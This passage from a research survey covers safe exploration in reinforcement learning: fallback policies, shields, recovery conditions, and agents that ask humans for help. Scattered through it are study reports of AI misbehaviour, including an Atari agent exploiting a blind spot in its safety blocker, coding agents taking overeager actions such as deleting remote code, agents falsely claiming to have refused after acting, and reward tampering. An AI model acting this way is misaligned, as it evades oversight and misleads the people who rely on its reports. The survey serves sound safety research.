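Many systems have a safe fallback policy before they begin to learn. A warehouse has an ordering rule that keeps it in business, a drone can land, and a surgical robot can withdraw its blade and stop. If an agent can run such a policy itself, it doesn't need an advisor. It explores on its own and switches to the fallback when its plan looks too risky.

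Kosoy and Plaut et al. prove regret bounds for a single uninterrupted run in an environment with traps. Depending on the switching rule, guarantees for fallback policies usually either don't bound regret, don't cover a single uninterrupted run, or don't allow for traps.

### A budget for exploration

Suppose a company tests new designs for its website and is willing to lose at most 10 per cent of the revenue that the current design would bring. Wu and co-authors, in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), express this as a budget that must never fall below zero:

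budget = reward so far − (1 − α) × reward the baseline would have earned so far.

The baseline is the current design, and α is 0.1. If the baseline earns 0.5 per step, each step with it adds 0.05 to the budget, while a step with a new design that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. The agent must therefore use the baseline nine times to build up enough budget for one trial that might earn nothing. A new design that earns 0.6 adds 0.15 per step, so successful trials allow further ones. With α = 0.01, the agent would need 99 baseline steps before a trial that might earn nothing.

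In an MDP, an action can be harmless now but lead to states where the agent can no longer earn enough. Running the baseline may not refill the budget either, because the baseline now starts from a worse state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by adding a check to UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, which keeps to one policy for a whole phase. Before each phase, their agent does the following:

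1. It computes an optimistic policy as UCRL2 does.
2. It estimates the lowest plausible reward of this policy over the longest time the phase can last, which is one step more than the previous phase.
3. It adds the lowest plausible rewards of all earlier phases and subtracts a correction for the time each policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern.
4. If the total is at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline for this phase and learns from what it observes.

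With high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint on every step of a single uninterrupted run, and its regret is of order √T, like that of UCRL2. The number of steps it has to spend running the baseline may also be of order √T, whereas a constant number is enough in a bandit. In a simulated stock-control problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The new algorithm always satisfied the constraint, while UCRL2 often violated it early on.

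The proof by Garcelon and colleagues requires every policy to eventually lead from any state to any other, which rules out traps. This is stricter than UCRL2's assumption that some policy does so. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

The a-safe world shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose state s₁ gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the baseline always takes action a, and α is 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the agent has built up a budget of 90. A phase of 45 steps without reward would use about 36 of that, so the budget allows the agent to try action b, which takes it to s₂, where the baseline earns nothing. The budget runs out after 111 steps, and the agent can never refill it.

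If an agent can offset later losses with reward it earned earlier, it can also perform poorly for long stretches, even in environments without traps. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires an expected reward close to the baseline's in every episode. Offsetting makes even less sense where safety is at stake, since avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier one.

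### A safety margin in every episode

A constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected cost of each episode must not exceed a limit c. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes the agent knows a safe policy whose expected cost c₀ is below c. The agent estimates costs pessimistically by adding a margin of error that shrinks as 1/√N after N visits. It runs only the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and c. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most c.

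With high probability, this agent never exceeds the limit. Over K episodes of H steps, the main term of its regret is

Õ(H³ √(S³AK) / (c − c₀)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The difference c − c₀ is the safety margin, and halving it doubles the bound.

A method from Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, shows more directly how the margin pays for exploration. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses at random between the safe policy and one it has learned. In the version that Zuo and Stradi (2026) describe in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, the probability of the safe policy, for a single constraint, is

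λ = (w − c) / (w − c₀),

where w is the highest plausible cost of the learned policy. If w is below the limit, λ is zero.

Suppose a hospital accepts 10 fatal errors per 10,000 operations, the safe policy causes 2, and the learned policy might cause 100. Then λ is about 0.92, and the robot uses the learned policy in about 8 per cent of operations. If the safe policy causes 9, the robot can use the learned policy in only about 1 per cent. A small margin between the safe policy's error rate and the accepted rate therefore slows learning, because the agent learns most about a policy by running it.

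This rule keeps the risk within the limit on average over the random choice, but not for every patient. A patient whom the robot treats with the learned policy may face a risk of one in 100, ten times the limit.

Zuo and Stradi's paper, from October 2026, contains the strongest regret bound for this setting. Their agent first looks for a better fallback. It searches optimistically for policies with a large margin, checks them pessimistically and mixes them with the original safe policy so that it stays within the limit throughout. If the original margin is d and the largest possible one is ρ, it finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within Õ(1/(dρ)) episodes. It then uses this policy as its fallback and achieves a regret of

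Õ(√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)).

No safe algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, and ignoring all other factors, the 2024 bound for the method of Stradi and colleagues is 10 million. A new analysis of the same method lowers it to 100,000, and the search for a better fallback lowers it to 2,200.

The agent needs to know a safe policy from the start. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep regret sublinear and be safe in every episode, even in simple bandits. They consider the requirement mild because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses linear approximations to extend the approach to environments too large for a table of states. The number of episodes in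 which its agent runs the safe policy grows only as the logarithm of K.

All these bounds rely on resets. The agent chooses between the policies before each episode, so the safe policy always begins in a starting state, and c₀ is its cost from there. Its cost from the middle of a failed operation may be much higher. Resets also release the agent from any trap it enters.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

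An agent without resets can restrict itself to places from which it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a skier who avoids valleys that have no lift. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ.

The probability reflects the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Suppose a rover could enter a valley with two exits. One leads home and the other to a dead end, and the rover considers each equally likely to be the way home. A way back certainly exists, but any return policy that commits to one exit has only a one-half chance of working. The valley is therefore not 0.9-safe unless the rover can learn more before it has to choose.

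Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the uncertain environment with an average one and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. It then computes the best return policy, followed by the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. In one test, it overestimated a 20 per cent risk of having no way back as about 40 per cent.

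They also simulated rovers for 15,000 steps on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. A rover using an ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. The table shows how much each rover learned about the terrain, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
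| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the one without a safety condition. But the algorithm recomputes its plan after every step, and the safety condition limits the risk of each plan rather than of the whole run. If each of 100 plans in a row carried the full 2 per cent risk allowed, the rover would have only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding every trap.

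*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proves a guarantee for the whole run. Its agent, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if some measurable quantity, such as stability, is at or above a threshold, and the paper assumes that this quantity changes gradually between similar states. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the quantity is at least 5 at one point and changes by at most 1 per metre, every point within 2 metres is safe.

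SafeMDP starts from a small set of safe states. It enters a new state only if it is confident that the state is safe and can get there and back through safe states. It measures the state it is least certain about among those that could enlarge the safe set. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements.

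On another map of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version that did not account for the need to return got stuck, and another that did not account for the steepness of slopes crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Turchetta and colleagues used a less cautious setting than their theorem requires, so the experiment does not test the theorem's guarantee.

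Neither method has a regret bound, and requiring that the agent always be able to return can make low regret impossible. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, such an agent will enter neither place, and it will stay in Purgatory forever if it can. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limit. It proves that an episodic agent becomes nearly optimal only among the policies it can reach from its initial safe set by safe changes, so the agent cannot reach a better policy if there are only unsafe policies in between.

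A reliable way back to a starting region can also replace the resets that other methods assume. The agent in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) selects only trajectories that are likely to stay safe and end in a region where it can begin again. *Back to Base* (2025) adds a filter that corrects a learning agent's actions for the same purpose. Without a filter, the agent was unsafe in more than 99 per cent of training episodes. An ordinary safety filter prevented most of this unsafe behaviour but left the agent far from the region where the next episode should begin.

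### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions and replaces any that would violate a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and co-authors construct shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. One can find the safe states by starting with the states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly removing those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are none left to remove. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent among the remaining states.

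The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so a simple shield can protect a very complicated agent. In Alshiekh et al.'s experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement. Their shield needs only a set of possible transition probabilities, which can come from data. It allows exactly those policies that satisfy the rule with the required probability for every choice of transition probabilities in the set. However, if the agent collects the data itself before the shield exists, it is unprotected while doing so.

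Engineers have used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for much longer. They originally developed it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarizes the usual version, in which the monitor switches to the safe controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

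Shields and Simplex work in environments with traps and in a single uninterrupted run, but they guarantee safety, not reward. If the shield keeps the agent within a set of states where it can always get from any state to any other, UCRL2's regret bound applies within that set. The agent then approaches the best policy that the shield allows, which may be far from the best policy overall. The designer has also solved the problem of traps beforehand by supplying the model.

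| Switching rule | Traps | Uninterrupted run | Regret bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration budget | no | yes | order √T | every policy eventually reaches every state |
| Safe policy in a constrained MDP | only until the next reset | no | order √K | a safe policy with a known margin |
| Assured return | yes | yes | none | a good prior model, or known transitions and a safe starting region |
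| Shield or Simplex | yes | yes | none in general | a model of what is unsafe, or a verified controller |

Work on controlling simple linear systems comes closest to combining all three. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study an agent that must keep a single coordinate, such as a vehicle's position across a lane, within safe limits for an entire run. The next position is a linear function of the current position and the agent's action, plus random noise, and the agent does not know the coefficients. With high probability it never leaves the safe region, so the guarantee is useful even when a single departure would be fatal. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), or √T if the noise varies widely enough, up to logarithmic factors. In a second paper with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) show that safety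 limits can speed up learning, because controllers suited to those limits reveal more about the system. These results cover only one dimension and rely on linearity, which lets the agent infer a great deal about states it has never visited.

### The fallback must work from the state where the switch happens

A surgical robot can safely withdraw its blade and stop before the first cut, but doing so after it has opened an artery may kill the patient. A fallback is therefore safe only from certain states, and the agent has to switch to it before leaving those states.

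Suppose a car can change its speed by at most one square per step and is moving at four squares per step towards a wall. If it brakes now, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more squares before it stops, so it is still safe with nine free squares ahead. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it has five squares left and will hit the wall even if it brakes from then on. A monitor that rejects only actions that cause an immediate collision would intervene two steps too late.

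*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives a theorem based on this condition. The theorem requires a set of safe states that the backup policy never leaves once inside, and the agent must start in that set. On each step t, the agent may use its learned policy only if the backup could still bring it back to the set within N steps with probability at least 1 − ε_t. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the previous step's check ensures that it can still return. The probability of failure over the whole run is at most the sum of all the ε_t. For a total risk of 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, the agent can allow a failure probability of one in a million per step.

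The proof works by induction, so it fails if the agent misjudges even once what the backup can do. This is especially a problem when the backup is still learning. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy together with the task policy, and the region from which recovery is possible grows as the backup improves. Its analysis assumes that the backup is already safe from every initial state, and early in training the shield can allow an unsafe action.

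To limit regret, the agent also needs to know how much reward the fallback can still earn from the current state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) considers agents that switch to a safe policy mid-episode. The proof splits the episode at the switch and uses a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's value from that point on.

Kosoy's sane advisor has to meet the same condition. It must avoid traps in every state, including states it would never have entered alone. A surgeon who never damages an artery may have little practice in repairing one, and so could fail the condition when a learning robot has damaged an artery and needs help.

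A weak fallback also restricts what the agent can learn. In a Simplex system, the high-performance controller may operate only where the safe controller can still recover, and engineers can certify only part of that region. A cautious estimate makes the monitor switch to the safe controller early, often when there is no real danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several safe controllers to address this problem. The robot computes the region for its current circumstances as it runs and can switch between the safe controllers, which gives the high-performance controller more room. The system stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

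## Experiments with agents that ask for help

In the regret theorems, the agent needs a reliable way to tell when to ask for help. Neither Kosoy's comparison of hypotheses nor the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues yet works for a neural network whose only input is the pixels of a game or the text of a conversation. Experimenters have therefore tried rougher signals, such as the network's confidence in its next action.

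### A person who blocks bad actions

In early experiments, a person decided when to step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over. It worked much like a shield but without a model of the game.

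The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At that rate, if deaths were independent, the agent would still have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

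An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed. In this game, an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. After 16 million frames, random exploration led the agent to a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker did not react if the agent waited for its pursuer, and the agent learned to die there for the extra points. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

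Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes, but could still cause them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was probably because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 as training continued.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour involved. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these numbers gives about 4.4 hours. Training a Blocker takes longer if the agent is already safer, because the remaining errors are rarer. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

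According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), operators in robot learning generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction themselves.

### Asking for a reset

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) have the agent do the monitoring. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still recover from its current state. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment.

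The person also labels the states the agent has visited as reversible or irreversible, but only needs to check a few of them. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search finds the point where the agent got stuck. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels.

| Simulated task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | the mug lands outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
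| Inserting a peg | the peg falls off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | the "cheetah" robot lands on its back | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, the agent needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, and the number of resets levelled off as training went on. On difficult manipulation tasks, earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. PAINT eventually succeeded at the mug task almost every time. A variant that treated all unlabelled states as reversible, instead of using the classifier's predictions, succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time.

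The agent had considerable help from the start, including 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states for the mug task. When its rule was to ask for help if its expected reward was low, it needed about half as many resets but performed much worse in the end.

PAINT's agent asks for help after an error, so the method relies on a person being able to undo it. In the peg task, a peg on the floor is not a trap because a person can put it back. After asking for help in this task, the agent acts at random for 300 steps to collect more examples of irreversible states before the person resets the environment. A surgical robot needs a signal before it severs an artery, because asking for a reset afterward is too late.

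### An agent that has learned the wrong goal

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, looked for such a signal in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so an agent that ran to the right did as well as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

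The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the action for that step. The researchers tested each rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one of them, for example, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below some threshold. All five did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked, and they did about equally well. However, the agent asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin.

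The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and treats a new observation as unfamiliar if it lands far from the centre. Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the five uncertainty rules when it used the agent's internal representation of the game, but only barely when it used the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up only a few pixels.

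An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability on every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and much better than the uncertainty rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked because it brought in the mentor early in the level. They found that the better version of Deep SVDD also spread its requests over the whole level, with no correlation between the requests and the appearance of the coin. The detector may therefore have helped for the same reason as random asking, not because it recognized what had changed.

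To see how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two ideal ones directly on the test levels, which a real agent could not do. Agents with these rules did far better than all the others, and better than the mentor playing alone. The agent whose rule used the raw image asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The agent whose rule used its internal representation asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. This second agent ignored the coin and asked for help near ledges, where coins often lay.

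The likely explanation is that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin, because the coin's position never mattered during training. A distance rule that uses such a representation would treat two scenes that differ only in the coin's position as nearly identical, and local generalization would fail when those scenes require different actions. The raw image does show the coin, but moving a small coin hardly changes a distance that counts differing pixels.

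### A benchmark of nineteen environments

Results from one game, CoinRun, might not carry over to others. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark, YRC-Bench, and reports results for 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent first masters a set of training tasks without interacting with the expert. It is then tested on different tasks, where it decides at every step whether to act itself or let the expert act.

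Each step the expert takes reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always leaves the task to the expert earns a net reward of about zero. The benchmark combines the results for several values of α into one score because the appropriate penalty for using the expert varies between applications.

A designer has to choose the threshold for asking for help before seeing the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it by rehearsing on the training tasks, where a deliberately undertrained agent stands in for the novice and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best-scoring method used this rehearsal. They left out environments where they could not make the rehearsal realistic enough, so the rehearsal may work less well elsewhere.

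None of the 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the agent's confidence in its actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas the better version of Deep SVDD had outperformed such rules in the earlier CoinRun study.

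The researchers again trained an ideal rule with access to the expert and the test tasks. It did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead of in the rehearsal made little difference, except in two games, so better thresholds would not close most of the gap. The researchers conclude that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule. In 15 environments, the ideal rule worked better when its inputs included the raw observation, which suggests that agents trained to work alone often do not represent the information needed to decide when to ask for help.

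Both studies judge detectors mainly by the resulting reward, not by the share of unfamiliar states they catch. But an agent with a nearly perfect detector should clearly outperform one that asks at random, and in CoinRun the agent using Deep SVDD did not. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues assumes perfect distances, so it does not apply to agents with imperfect detectors. The experiments also do not test the distance rule in their querying algorithm, which compares a state with individual earlier ones, whereas Deep SVDD measures how far an observation is from a single centre.

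### Language-model agents

Language-model agents run commands, edit files and send messages, and they cannot always undo these actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to consult its user. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

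However, Claude Code often stopped for reasons that had little to do with safety. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. A Claude model classified the reasons, and the researchers could not check the underlying conversations because of privacy rules.

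The company also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 0.8 per cent, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of all actions. These figures are separate, so they do not show how many of the apparently irreversible actions a person approved beforehand.

An agent that always asks may still get little protection from the answers. By default, Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model checks the riskier actions instead of the user. The table shows the error rates of this check with a fast filter alone and with the full system, which re-examines whatever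 the filter flags.

| | Fast filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is one that goes beyond what the user authorized. For instance, one agent deleted remote copies of code because it misread an instruction. The full system avoids about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions but misses more of the dangerous ones. The test included only 52 cases, so the true share of overeager actions the system misses could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

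Agents can also misreport what they have done. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognize when not to act, found that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A test that checks only the final message would count these cases as successes.

Whether an agent asks also depends on what its tools show it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studies agents about to make an irreversible change to a customer's record. When a search returned only the first matching customer, even the newest models acted as though there were no others. When it listed every match, agents went ahead less often, but they also saw another customer's data. One remedy is for the server to check a detail the user supplies, such as the street. When users were truthful and knew the detail, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one matching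 customer.

A simple program can catch some errors before they happen, without asking anyone. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, checked 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, before they ran. The check caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands but also rejected 10 per cent of the valid ones. It cannot replace approval, because a valid command may still delete the wrong files.

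Althoubi also shows that an agent may get no sign of its mistake. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that referred to line numbers corrupted it 99.1 per cent of the time without raising an error. An agent that gets no such signal cannot learn from its errors, like Plaut and colleagues' agent.

### Rare and final errors

These experiments test whether an agent can recognize when it needs help, which current networks often fail to do. They provide much less evidence about irreversible errors, because game levels restart and a person can put the peg back on the table. An agent that misses the coin in CoinRun loses at most 10 points, and the loss does not carry over to the next level.

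The experiments in CoinRun and YRC-Bench also leave open whether an agent needs less help over time, which is a central guarantee of the theorems. In CoinRun, the mentor's answers replaced the agent's actions but did not change its policy, so the agent could not learn to need less help. The number of requests in PAINT did level off, but each request led to a reset. The simulated mentors were always available, and YRC-Bench applied a fixed penalty for using their help.

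Rare errors are difficult to test for, even where they do no lasting harm. If an agent completed 1,000 independent levels without a failure, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of levels. To show with the same confidence that a robot's risk is below one in a million per operation, they would need about three million independent operations without a failure. Even if a person could judge each operation in 0.8 seconds, as in Pong, checking them all would take about 28 days without a break.

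## When the advisor is mistaken, compromised or better informed

A surgeon who supervises a robot may slip, misunderstand what the robot is doing or be busy with another patient. Each violates a different assumption in the regret theorems, and some do far more damage than others.

### Rare mistakes

Suppose an advisor has a one in 10,000 chance of a ruinous slip on each delegation. The risk of ruin is about 1 per cent over 100 delegations and 63 per cent over 10,000. Ignoring constants, Kosoy's agent delegates 100 times over a horizon of 100 million steps, and does not reach 10,000 delegations until the horizon is 10¹⁶ steps. An advisor who controlled all 100 million steps would make about 10,000 ruinous slips, so an agent that rarely delegates could be much safer than its advisor.

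This calculation assumes that the agent acts safely between delegations. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm does not guarantee this if the advisor sometimes errs, because it blocks an action only if the advisor's probability of taking it is exactly zero under some hypothesis. In the two-world example, suppose the advisor takes the fatal action once in 10,000 decisions. If the hypotheses describe this advisor correctly, both actions have positive probability under both hypotheses, so both pass the check and the agent never delegates. It draws one of the two worlds at random and has an even chance of taking the fatal action on its first step.

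A natural fix is to allow an action only if the advisor takes it with probability above a small threshold δ under every hypothesis. With δ at one in 10,000, the agent in the example delegates its first step. The advisor almost certainly takes the safe action, which lowers the probability of the wrong world to one in 10,000. If the discard threshold is higher than that, the agent discards the wrong world and acts alone from then on. The risk for the whole run is then one in 10,000 instead of one in two.

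In a forum discussion, Kosoy said that extending the result to small error probabilities would be straightforward, provided they are much smaller than ε, but had not worked this out for this algorithm. The designer has to know both probabilities to get the best rate. As with the β-rational advisor, vanishing regret would still require more care over longer horizons.

Theorems that compare the agent with its mentor remain true when the mentor errs, but they guarantee less. If each of the mentor's actions carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps is below one in 10⁴³. In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, a regret of 0.03 means the agent's chance is at least 97 per cent of the mentor's.

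Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events limits what the agent causes but not what the mentor causes while in control. The probability of deferring goes to zero, but the total number of deferrals may grow without limit. For example, if the agent deferred with probability 1/√t on step t, it would defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first 100 million. The mentor with the one in 10,000 error rate would then have an 18 per cent chance of causing ruin by the millionth step and an 86 per cent chance by the 100 millionth.

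Michael Cohen, in *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, answers the objection that such a system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. He grants that if the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would have too, but he does not count this against the proposal. His reply is convincing where the mentor would otherwise do the whole job alone and be just as dangerous, but weaker where the agent puts the mentor into situations the mentor would never have reached alone.

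A guarantee that measures an agent against a person also assumes that behaving like a person is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction. If they are right, a human mentor is a reasonable standard for avoiding extinction, but an imitator may still copy the mentor's ordinary mistakes.

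### Plans the advisor does not understand

ε-sanity is a condition on single steps, so the agent can carry out plans that its advisor would almost never complete. Suppose the best plan has 20 steps and the advisor takes the right one 5 per cent of the time in each state. The advisor would complete the plan without a detour about once in 10²⁶ attempts, whereas the agent can learn to complete it every time. But the advisor must avoid traps even in the state after step 19, which no person may ever have seen.

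In a forum discussion, a reader told Kosoy that an advisor would have to understand much of the AI system's decision-making, including its model of the world, to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take an optimal one. The reader asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists.

Kosoy agreed that people might be sane when they act alone but not when they share control with an AI system. Someone who takes over halfway through a plan does not know the reasoning behind the earlier steps, even if they would have reasoned the same way. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of the reasons for each plan. The diary is part of the environment, and the agent assumes that writing in it has no side effects. The agent may take only actions that the advisor might take, so it has to keep the diary too, and the advisor can read it before taking over.

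The reader still objected that if the system starts to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who knows nothing about reactors cannot judge the next step. Kosoy replied that such an advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the agent would not do so either. The reader considered this the same as requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but argued that here the transparency follows from the delegation rule, so the designer need not add it separately.

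Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in when they see danger may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complex for the mentor ever to stumble into. Delegation relies instead on what the advisor would do, which is easier to trust than the advisor's ability to spot danger in someone else's plan.

Kosoy acknowledges in another discussion that the diary could be misleading even if the advisor could have written every sentence in it. An agent could include every argument for a plan that the advisor might have thought of and leave out every argument against it. Kosoy hopes to address this with a form of debate. The diary is still an informal proposal, and no theorem supports it.

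In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post by Cohen, Kosoy describes two weaker assumptions about the advisor's judgement. Under the first, the advisor only has to take a "good enough" action now and then, and the agent approaches the best policy that consists of such actions. The second replaces the true environment with the advisor's beliefs about it, so the agent does as well as possible according to those beliefs. Suppose a surgeon is 99 per cent sure that a drug is harmless for a patient and gives it because the expected benefit outweighs the risk. The agent may learn to give it too. If the drug kills the patient, the guarantee still holds, because it covers only the expected outcome under the surgeon's beliefs. Kosoy argues that building such an agent is still the best available strategy from the advisor's point of view.

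### Corrupted advice and rewards

Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the rewards or advice the agent receives there are no longer reliable. This can happen when someone cuts off communication with the operator who advises the agent, manipulates the operator or takes the operator's place, or when the agent tampers with its own reward signal.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, studies this problem for rewards. In their model, a sensor error may make a state with a small true reward appear to give the maximum reward, and an ordinary learning agent may come to prefer that state. They find that traditional methods do poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions.

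Kosoy introduced corrupt states for the β-rational advisor and then extended them to an advisor that is only sane. The method treats corruption as a trap. In every hypothesis, the designer replaces each corrupt state with a state that the agent cannot leave and where the reward is 0. The agent then runs the usual algorithm.

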